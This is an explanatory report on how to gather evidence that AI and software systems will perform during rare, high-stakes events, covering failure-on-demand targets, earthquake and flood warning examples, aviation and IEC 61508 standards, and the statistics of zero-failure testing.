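# Evidence for trusting AI systems that must handle rare, high-stakes events

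## Why rare events are hard to test for

Some AI systems matter most during rare events. A flood-warning model processes ordinary river readings on nearly every day it runs, but its value depends on the few days when a river rises fast. People who buy, regulate or rely on such a system want to know how it will perform on those days, and its performance on ordinary days gives them little evidence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have worked on this problem for decades. It is harder with machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, because engineers cannot yet inspect a trained model and work out what it will do in a new case.

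### Three situations

An earthquake alarm rarely has to sound, because a destructive earthquake may strike a given city only once in several decades.

A driverless car has to act throughout every trip, but serious failures are rare. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). A driverless car that matched this rate would average nearly 100 million miles between fatal accidents.

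One example is an AI system that advises a head of government on whether a report of incoming nuclear missiles is real. Its designers have no record of real attacks to consult, because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles.

This difference determines what evidence is available. The owner of an earthquake alarm can use evidence from past earthquakes, and a car company can accumulate miles, though it needs a great many. Neither kind of evidence is available for the nuclear adviser, so an assessor has to argue from events similar to the feared one.

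### Terms

A *demand* is an occasion on which a system must act, such as an earthquake for an earthquake alarm. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails when one occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, recommend its average as a measure for safety functions that seldom have to act. The international definition, which IADC's *Probability of Failure on Demand* reproduces, covers both equipment that had already failed before the demand and equipment that fails because of it. For example, a seismometer that broke unnoticed in March can cause the alarm to fail on demand in October.

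For a system that works continuously, engineers use a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per hour. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) gives one example of a failure rate and one of failures per demand. Flight-critical electronics in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. People doubted that anyone could demonstrate that level, and a fresh analysis of the whole reactor found that one in 1,000 would be enough, which engineers can in principle check.

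A program that does the same thing each time with the same input can still have a probability of failure, because, as Littlewood explains, nobody knows which inputs will make it fail or which inputs it will receive. Since the inputs vary with where and how the system is used, every such probability needs a statement of *operating conditions*, meaning the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. An alarm that fails on one demand in 100 in a region with dense sensors may do much worse in a region with few. Tests yield a valid estimate only if testers draw them at random from the operating conditions, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this.

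*Trustworthiness* is how well a system does what people rely on it to do. *Trust* is how willing a person or institution is to rely on it, which may be more or less than it deserves. The two can differ for a long time when the events a system must handle are rare. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that when new products are introduced quickly, people may assume they perform well until failures show otherwise.

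### How a spam filter earns trust

A large mail provider's spam filter sorts millions of messages a day. Users correct its mistakes within hours by moving good messages out of the junk folder or marking bad ones as spam. Most mistakes are only briefly annoying, so the provider can release a promising but unproven filter, watch how it performs and fix it. Within weeks, people trust the filter roughly as much as they should.

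None of the three systems above has all these advantages. The earthquake alarm has too few cases to test it on. The driverless car has many, but nearly every mile is uneventful, and an error that would be informative may kill someone. Even one serious mistake by the nuclear adviser would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning.

### Four difficulties

Rare events provide few outcomes by which to judge a system. Suppose a city's alarm has warned correctly of three destructive earthquakes out of three. A flawless alarm would have this record, but an alarm that fails in one earthquake out of five would also have it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51). The thousands of quiet days in between don't help to tell the two apart, since both alarms would have stayed silent. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for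 scalable embodied AI systems*, meaning that most of the available data carry little information about the events that matter for safety. The number of trials needed to show that a system meets a reliability target can be calculated, and for strict targets it is very large.

When examples are scarce, developers are also tempted to use the same cases for development and testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) discuss software that looks for signs of nuclear weapons programmes, where real examples are sparse. They find it difficult or impossible to assemble a representative test set. If teams repeatedly reuse their few cases, information from the test leaks into development and the scores come out too high.

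A model may perform worst on rare, high-stakes events because its training data contains few examples of them. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples. If 10 examples in 100,000 show the rare event, a model can get all 10 wrong and still have a very low average error. The National Academies committee concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

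Google's earthquake alarm for Android phones has shown this kind of weakness. The phones' motion sensors pick up the first shaking, a server combines their signals to estimate the magnitude, and phones farther away receive a warning before the more damaging waves arrive. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the system had detected over 18,000 earthquakes and issued alerts for more than 2,000 of them. The median error of its first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years.

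When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to The Decoder. Each whole step in magnitude is about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000. About ten million people were close enough to receive the highest level of alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. The system sent 469 alerts at that level.

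Users' opinions were a poor guide to this weakness. Of the more than 1.5 million people who answered Google's survey, 85% found the alerts very helpful. But Google put the survey inside the alerts, so only people who received a warning could answer it.

A shortage of large earthquakes in the data may have caused this bad miss, but one miss does not prove it. Tests of another algorithm on the same earthquake suggest a more specific explanation, which leads to the next difficulty.

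Rare events can differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, and a design choice that works for ordinary events can then fail. The Turkish earthquake was unusual in size, duration and path. It began with a rupture of about magnitude 6.8 on one fault and then spread to another, larger one. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* describes a replay of the recorded signals through EPIC, an algorithm that uses conventional seismic stations. EPIC's estimate peaked at 6.7 because it worked from four seconds of data at a time, which suits small earthquakes that end quickly but missed the later growth of this one. QuakeUp, an algorithm with a longer window, reached 7.5, but only 40 seconds after the start, by which time many people close to the fault would already have felt the strongest shaking.

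Combinations of conditions also multiply faster than anyone can test them. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. He et al. call this growth the "curse of dimensionality". Testers who check each unusual condition separately will therefore leave most combinations untried.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the public earthquake alarm for the American West Coast, warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports preliminary findings that a communications fault produced false readings from three stations, a seismometer malfunctioned at a fourth, and local noise set off a fifth. Such noise is common at city stations, though seldom strong enough to matter. The system's safeguards against false signals did not stop the alert.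 A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that, to his knowledge, the agency had never had a false alert like this one, so a reviewer who studied earlier false alerts would have found no close precedent.

Driverless cars also encounter rare combinations of events. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have contained that sequence.

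Any forecast from past performance assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a software update can break that assumption. Littlewood notes that an attempted repair may fail or introduce a new fault. Even after a perfect repair, nobody knows how much more reliable the system is without knowing how often the old fault would have caused trouble. Retraining a machine-learning model can change its behaviour in cases unrelated to the reason for the update. According to the National Academies committee, most safety standards therefore require manufacturers or operators to retest and recertify a system after a change.

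Software updates make the shortage of outcomes worse for systems that are rarely needed. A supplier may replace the software dozens of times between one great earthquake and the next, so no single version builds up a record. Google changed its magnitude estimation after its alerts failed in the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 2023. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and 99% precision (the share of alerts that were correct) in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Turkey. The 2023 failure is now evidence about an older version, and the later success came in a much smaller earthquake, so neither shows how the present software would handle another 7.8. Freezing the software would keep old evidence relevant, but it would leave known faults in place. Conditions would also keep changing. Anderson and colleagues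 call for constant re-evaluation because the data that a system receives drift away from the data that trained it.

### Why high average accuracy is weak evidence

If a test set has 100,000 cases and 10 of them are the rare event, a program that always answers "no event" is 99.99% accurate, even though it misses all 10. A rival system that catches all 10 but raises 50 false alarms is 99.95% accurate, so a buyer who ranks the two by accuracy will choose the first one.

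The median error of the Android alarm has the same limitation. Over thousands of earthquakes, the median would be almost the same whether the estimate for the largest one was perfect or off by three units.

Ordinary accuracy can fall far short of a safety target even on a test without rare events. The National Academies committee cites 97.0% as the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and compares it with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. The 3% error rate is about 30 million times higher than that requirement allows, though the comparison is rough because a car does not depend on a single reading of a single image. In its chapter on research needs, the committee adds that machine learning evaluations usually look only at accuracy on the task.

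An assessor should therefore ask for a separate count of the results on the rare events, which in the example above is 0 out of 10. Even 10 out of 10 would be weak evidence, because a single failure would have lowered the score by ten percentage points.

An assessor first needs a precise claim about what the system must do, under which operating conditions, and how often it may fail. The assessor can then calculate how many direct trials would be needed to test that claim. If there are too many to run, the assessor can turn to past events, simulation, tests of the people who will rely on the system, and a gradual introduction into use. It then remains to combine the results, add independent backups, and decide how far these measures can justify relying on a system built for an event that has never happened.

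## Stating what the system must do and how often it may fail

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude from the record of aircraft accidents that modern airliners have crashed because engineers wrote the wrong safety requirements, not because they failed to check that the aircraft met them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Testing a system against an incomplete requirement doesn't reveal what the requirement left out, so an assessor should settle the claim about the system before looking at evidence for it.

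The process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe begins with naming the event and the conditions, listing the ways the system can fail, choosing a comparison, and setting a tolerable frequency for each failure.

### A claim for a flood-warning system

Consider a hypothetical flood-warning system, with invented figures, for a valley town that the river floods once every ten years on average. Each morning an AI model reads the upstream gauges and the weather forecast, and either sounds an alarm for that day or stays silent.

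The event needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. People could argue afterwards about what counts as "a serious flood", so the town council defines a flood as the river rising more than four metres at the town bridge. The conditions include the season, the state of the gauges and how fast the water can rise, and they need an upper limit. Nuclear engineers set this limit with a "design basis", the worst conditions that a plant must cope with, such as the largest credible tsunami. The council chooses a six-metre flood with a third of the gauges out of action. The supplier promises nothing beyond that limit, so the town needs another plan for worse conditions.

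To list the ways to fail, engineers can take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as part of a method called HAZOP. For the valley it yields four failures:

- Missed event: the river floods and no alarm sounds.
- False alarm: the alarm sounds and no flood comes.
- Late action: the alarm sounds less than two hours before the flood, which is too late for everyone to leave.
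- Harmful action: the alarm sounds in time but sends residents down a road that is about to flood.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extra prompts for AI, such as asking what would happen if an output "is a lie". If the valley's system also answered residents' questions, it might tell them that a bridge was open when it had no information about the bridge. Engineers' fixes may also add to the list. For example, requiring two gauges to agree before the alarm sounds would reduce false alarms, but one broken gauge could then prevent a real alarm.

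The comparison depends on what the town has now. A system that catches nine floods in ten is better than a warden who watches the river and catches four in five, but worse than an automatic siren that catches 19 in 20. If the town has no warnings at all, nearly any detection is a gain, but every false alarm is a disruption the town didn't have before.

The tolerable frequencies come from the consequences. Suppose the council will accept one flood without timely warning in 1,000 years. Since the valley floods once in ten years, there will be about 100 floods in that time, and the system may fail on one of them. Its probability of failure on demand must therefore be no more than 1%:

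(1 unwarned flood ÷ 1,000 years) ÷ (1 flood ÷ 10 years) = 1 ÷ 100

That 1% must cover late alarms as well as missed floods, because both leave residents without time to escape. The council regards directions that send residents into the floodwater as worse than no warning, and allows them in one flood in 1,000. With each false alarm, the town loses a day's work and faces some risk of road accidents. The council will accept about four false alarms in ten years, or roughly one per 1,000 days.

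The council should choose these limits because its residents bear the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political issue that involves asking who has the risks and who has the benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety considered such questions, and the Health and Safety Executive explains how it decides them in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

The main claim is now that when a flood reaches four to six metres at the bridge and at least two thirds of the gauges are working, the system gives at least two hours' warning 99 times out of 100. The claim also limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000 on a day without a flood.

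### Why most of the alarms are false

Suppose a flood warning system must detect at least 99% of floods and have at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day. If it only just meets these requirements in a place that floods once every ten years on average, most of its alarms will be false. Over ten years, or about 3,650 days, it will average about 3.65 false alarms and 0.99 true ones. The share of alarms that are true is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3.65), or about 21%.

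Most of the alarms are false because floods are rare. Days without a flood outnumber flood days by more than 3,600 to one, so even a tiny error rate on those days produces more false alarms than true ones. In a valley that flooded every year, the same system would give 9.9 true alarms in ten years and about as many false alarms as before, so 73% of its alarms would be true. An assessor who is told only that 79% of alarms are false can't tell whether the system is poor or floods are rare.

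Residents may also have a worse experience than the average suggests. If floods strike at random, about 37% of ten-year periods contain none, and every alarm in those periods is false. Learning how residents respond to that would require tests with people.

The council can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the system will then miss more floods. Suppose the model gives each day a risk score, and that the scores on flood days and on other days follow two bell curves of equal width. With the curves placed so that one threshold gives 99% detection and a 0.1% daily false-alarm chance, the rest of the trade-off follows:

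| Threshold | Floods detected | Daily false-alarm chance | False alarms in ten years | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 36.5 | 2.7% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 3.65 | 21% |
| High | 95.5% | 0.01% | 0.37 | 72% |

At the high threshold, most alarms are true, but the system misses between four and five floods in 100, which exceeds the council's limit. At the low threshold, it misses one in 1,000 but raises a false alarm every three or four months.

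The choice of threshold depends on how much worse a missed flood is than a false alarm. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one avoids about 33 false alarms in ten years and adds 0.009 missed floods, which is about 3,650 fewer false alarms for each extra missed flood. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids about 90 false alarms for each extra missed flood. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if a missed flood is between about 90 and 3,650 times as bad as a false alarm. A council that considers a missed flood 10,000 times as bad should choose the low threshold and accept more false alarms. Better gauges or a better model could reduce both kinds of error, which changing the threshold cannot do.

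### Two real false alarms

In December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of an earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The warning went out at 8:06 a.m. and reached people nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the system, cancelled the warning several minutes later.

The false readings came from near the California-Nevada border. ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations of its own in California, Oregon and Washington, according to an article posted by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, but it also takes data from stations in neighbouring states because people in its own three states can feel earthquakes that start there. ShakeAlert's stated operating conditions therefore have to cover those outside stations and the communication lines that connect them.

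The case also shows why "false alarm" needs a definition. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was the first "through and through" false alert. Earlier alerts had gone to too many people. An assessor who counts only alerts for earthquakes that did not happen will find one, but someone in a town that did not shake might count the earlier ones too.

USGS is now changing how the software recognises false triggers, and says detection must remain extremely fast. Waiting for more stations to detect the shaking would probably prevent some false alerts, but it would also leave people less time to take cover. The claim should state both the permitted delay and the permitted false alarms, because otherwise engineers could meet one limit by relaxing the other without saying so.

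Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking such warnings, had learned in training that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed this one, so he reported a false alarm.

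Sunlight was the likely cause. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight that looked like the glare of a rocket. The designers had given the satellite a shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, but near the equinox that angle let in far more of it. The Soviet Union had brought the system into service only that year. The next year it apparently added a satellite with a different view, so that at least one would always be free of reflections.

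Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces and one of the three analysts who traced the sunlight, disputes the claim, often made, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything because of that warning. Alerts passed automatically to higher command centres, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Soviet leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command and then waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on their own soil.

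Podvig's correction matters for setting a target because the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. The Soviet procedure could tolerate false alarms, which Podvig says were fairly common. If a launch had followed automatically, a single false alarm could have started a war. An assessor therefore can't set a tolerable false-alarm rate for a warning system without knowing who receives the warning, what else they can check, and how long they have. If someone later removes one of those checks, the tolerable rate has to change too.

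### How other industries set their targets

Aviation regulators set lower probability limits for failures with worse effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, limits the average probability per flight hour to about one in 100,000 for "major" failure conditions, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, and about one in ten million for "hazardous" ones. The limit is about one in a billion for "catastrophic" conditions, which would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft.

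British regulators worked out the figure of one in a billion from their standards for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted no more than one such accident per ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard together. They avoided this by supposing that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and giving each an equal share:

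(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

In *System Design and Analysis*, Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities wrote that they had "arbitrarily" assumed the 100 failure conditions. One in a billion is the allowance for a single condition, and the allowance for all of them together is 100 times higher. An AI developer who borrows the one-in-a-billion figure without counting the ways their system can fail won't know how often the system as a whole may fail.

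The FAA also requires more than a calculated probability. A system must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It gives separate ranges for equipment that must act no more than once a year and for equipment that must act more often or continuously:

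| Level | Probability of failure on demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

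Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the equipment to the risk they will tolerate, much as the valley's council did. The council's limit of one failure in 100 floods lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. This method depends on knowing how often the equipment will have to act. If a changing climate brought a flood every five years, the same system, still failing once in 100 floods, would leave the town unwarned once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000.

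Under the standard, engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures, but they control design faults mainly by following prescribed development methods. A trained model's errors resemble design faults because every copy makes the same mistake on the same input. A SIL calculated for the hardware therefore gives no assurance about the model.

For driverless cars, the usual target is to be safer than a human driver. A German government ethics committee held that approval is justifiable only if automated driving promises less harm than human driving. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) try to quantify this target. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, but only 1.1 per billion on motorways. A driverless car that used only motorways could therefore look almost four times as safe as the average human driver,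 even if it were only as safe as humans are on motorways.

Gottschalk and colleagues then assume that people will expect machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than humans do. They allot a tenth to a half of the remaining risk to the software that perceives the road, because other parts of the car can fail too. That software may therefore cause at most one death per 5 billion kilometres on the mildest assumptions, and one per 250 billion on the strictest. They describe these factors as ad hoc and call for public debate about them.

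The public may demand the stricter end of the range. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present road toll, would be a disaster. "Better than a human driver" is a usable target only if it specifies which drivers, on which roads, and by how much.

### The dispute over numbers for AI

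Critics of numerical targets for AI argue that the numbers give false precision. A buyer who reads "one failure in a million" in a specification may suppose that someone has measured it. The way earlier targets were set partly supports the critics. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target depends on an arbitrary figure of 100, and the targets for driverless cars depend on factors that the people who proposed them call ad hoc. The JAA stated that its methods did not apply directly to software, because nobody can tell how many errors remain in a finished program, and engineers understand trained models even less well than ordinary programs.

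Defenders of numerical targets reply that without one, there is no way to tell how much evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work on making AI more reliable but say that most of it does not amount to assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. Without a bound, a developer can call any improvement sufficient, and an opponent can always ask for one more test. Setting a number can also show that a requirement may be impossible to prove met, as happened with the first target for Sizewell B's shutdown software.

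The defenders have the better case for a system like the flood alarm. The critics mainly object to claims that a system has achieved a tiny failure rate, but a council can decide to accept one unwarned flood in 1,000 years without knowing how well the system works. The limit can also be rough. Even the FAA allows a calculated probability to exceed one in a billion by a factor of about three.

The objection is much stronger for general-purpose models, whose developers don't know what people will use them for. Without a defined event, there are no demands to count, so a failure rate has no meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby propose assessing a set of representative applications instead, which gives a failure rate for each application but not for the model as a whole. In their earlier report, they suggest that systems posing a risk to human existence might need a failure rate of one in a trillion.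 They call this and their other allocations speculative, and no test could come close to verifying a rate that low.

Stating the assessor's confidence helps avoid false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for two judgements about every system: how safe it is and how much confidence the assessment deserves. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. For the valley, the council would ask for 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than one flood in 100. Those two figures determine how many floods a direct test would need.

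## How much evidence direct trials would require

The most direct test of the valley's system is to wait for floods and count how often it fails to give two hours' warning. The best possible result is an unbroken run of successes, and the assessor needs to know how long that run must be to give the council its 95% confidence.

### The rule of three

If p is the probability of failure on demand, the system handles any one flood with probability 1 − p. If the floods are independent, it handles n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

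Suppose p is exactly 1%, the council's limit. The system has a 90% chance of getting through 10 floods without a failure, a 37% chance of getting through 100, and slightly under a 5% chance of getting through 299. A system with a higher p has a smaller chance in each case. If the town records 299 floods and no failures, either p is below 1% or the town has seen a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

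For any other target, the assessor finds the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So n is about 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule also works in reverse. After n successes and no failures, the *upper confidence bound* on p is about 3 ÷ n. An upper confidence bound is calculated from test results by a method that gives a value at or above the true failure probability in a stated share of repetitions, here 95%. Thirty floods without a failure give a bound of roughly 10%. The approximation is inaccurate for very short runs, so the assessor should use the exact formula for them. For example, the exact bound for the earthquake alarm with three correct warnings out of three is 63%.

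The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that 99.99% confidence raises it to 9.2, which would mean 917 floods for the valley.

If the system fails during the test, the assessor needs more trials to reach 95% confidence. The calculation then uses the chance of seeing at most one failure, or at most two, instead of the chance of seeing none. The table gives the number of trials for each case, rounded after the first row.

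| Highest acceptable p | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

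One failure lengthens the test by more than half, and two failures more than double it. Three billion trials at one per second would take 95 years.

A test that allows no failures also often rejects good systems. A flood alarm that fails once in 200 floods has half the failure rate the council allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 floods without a failure. An alarm that fails once in 1,000 floods would still fail about a quarter of such tests. If the council has time to test only 299 floods, an alarm must therefore be far better than the limit to be likely to pass.

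When trials are easy to run, a larger test that tolerates some failures is fairer. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of software that must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs. If the test uses 100,000 images and requires 99.99% confidence, the software passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. A test of this size isn't possible for events like floods, which are too rare to supply 100,000 cases.

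### One valley or many

The valley floods once in ten years, so 299 floods would take about 3,000 years.

The other parts of the council's claim would take very different amounts of time to test. The limit on false alarms is one per 1,000 days without a flood. Nearly every day is a trial, so about 3,000 days without a false alarm, or a little over eight years, would be enough. The most harmful failure, giving directions that send residents into the water, is the hardest to test directly. Its limit is one flood in 1,000, so a test would need about 3,000 floods, which would take 30,000 years.

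A supplier that installed the same system in 299 valleys, each flooding once in ten years, could expect 299 floods in a decade. Pooling the valleys' records would make it feasible to test the main claim, though testing the directions would still take a century.

Pooling assumes that every valley runs the same system and that the valleys in the pool resemble the one the assessor cares about. If they differ, the result describes the average valley. Suppose a tenth of the valleys are steep, and the river there rises too fast for the model, so the system fails in one flood in ten. It never fails elsewhere. Its average failure probability is 1%, which could satisfy the council's limit even though people in the steep valleys face ten times the risk they agreed to. An assessor can look at the steep valleys separately, but then has only about 30 floods as evidence.

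Independent trials are harder to get. One large storm can flood 30 valleys in a night, and all 30 systems may be relying on the same weather forecast. If they all give a warning, their success may reflect the luck or skill of that one forecast, and they may all fail if it misjudges the storm. In the extreme case, where the systems always succeed or fail together in a storm, 299 floods from ten storms amount to ten trials. Ten successes give an upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate, whereas counting every flood as a trial would give 1%.

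The truth will usually lie between those extremes, because valleys differ in soil, slope and gauges. A record without failures can't show where, because it has none to check for a common cause. The cautious choice is to count storms instead of floods, and to choose valleys far enough apart that the same storm seldom reaches more than one.

Gottschalk and colleagues address the same problem in video from driverless cars. A camera takes 20 to 30 frames a second, but successive frames show almost the same scene, so getting all of them right is hardly better evidence than getting one right. They judge that a car that has moved less than a metre is probably still in the same situation, and that after ten metres the new frame has little connection to the old one, so they count one frame for every one to ten metres. Showing directly that the car's perception software was safer than a human driver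 would still take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

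Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor Waymo had passed 20 million by 2020 and has driven far more since.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so a fleet would probably have to be much safer than people to pass. The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that nobody changes the car for 12.5 years. The required distance also depends on the chosen confidence level. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

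More informative answers take much longer. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it convincingly, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If they are only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

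Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations assume a known, fixed human death rate. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved. A test that took decades might therefore show only that a company's system was safer than human drivers had been when the test began.

Direct trials are practical for common events. Americans reported 190 crashes per 100 million miles, and the 100 cars could show that they match that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month. But a car that avoids small collisions may still be bad at avoiding fatal ones, so a low crash rate is not direct evidence of a low fatality rate.

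### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that is allowed to fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just meets this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

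Engineers usually repair faults as they find them during testing, and they can try to predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli examined whether this would save enough time. In one experiment, a program went from failing on 98% of inputs to failing on fewer than one in 1,000 as its programmers removed six faults. If the same trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

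Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a program's reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers repair them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

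They also calculated the chance that software that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for a further t hours without failing. For an observer who began with no knowledge of the failure rate, this chance is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours must first see a billion hours without a failure. Similarly, if an assessor knew nothing about a system before it handled 299 floods, it has about an even chance of handling the next 299.

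The gap between what a test can show and what aviation requires is several powers of ten, and no choice of statistical method closes it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the details of these arguments, such as how a statistician represents ignorance, are open to dispute. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by such testing.

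Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly. If a system made one decision a day, and engineers could test each decision in a tenth of a second, they could reach the flight requirement in about 16 months. The valley's flood alarm also makes one decision a day. Running it on 299 floods would take half a minute, if anyone had realistic data for that many floods and knew the right answer for each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then about the equipment that generates the inputs and decides whether each output is correct, rather than the number of trials.

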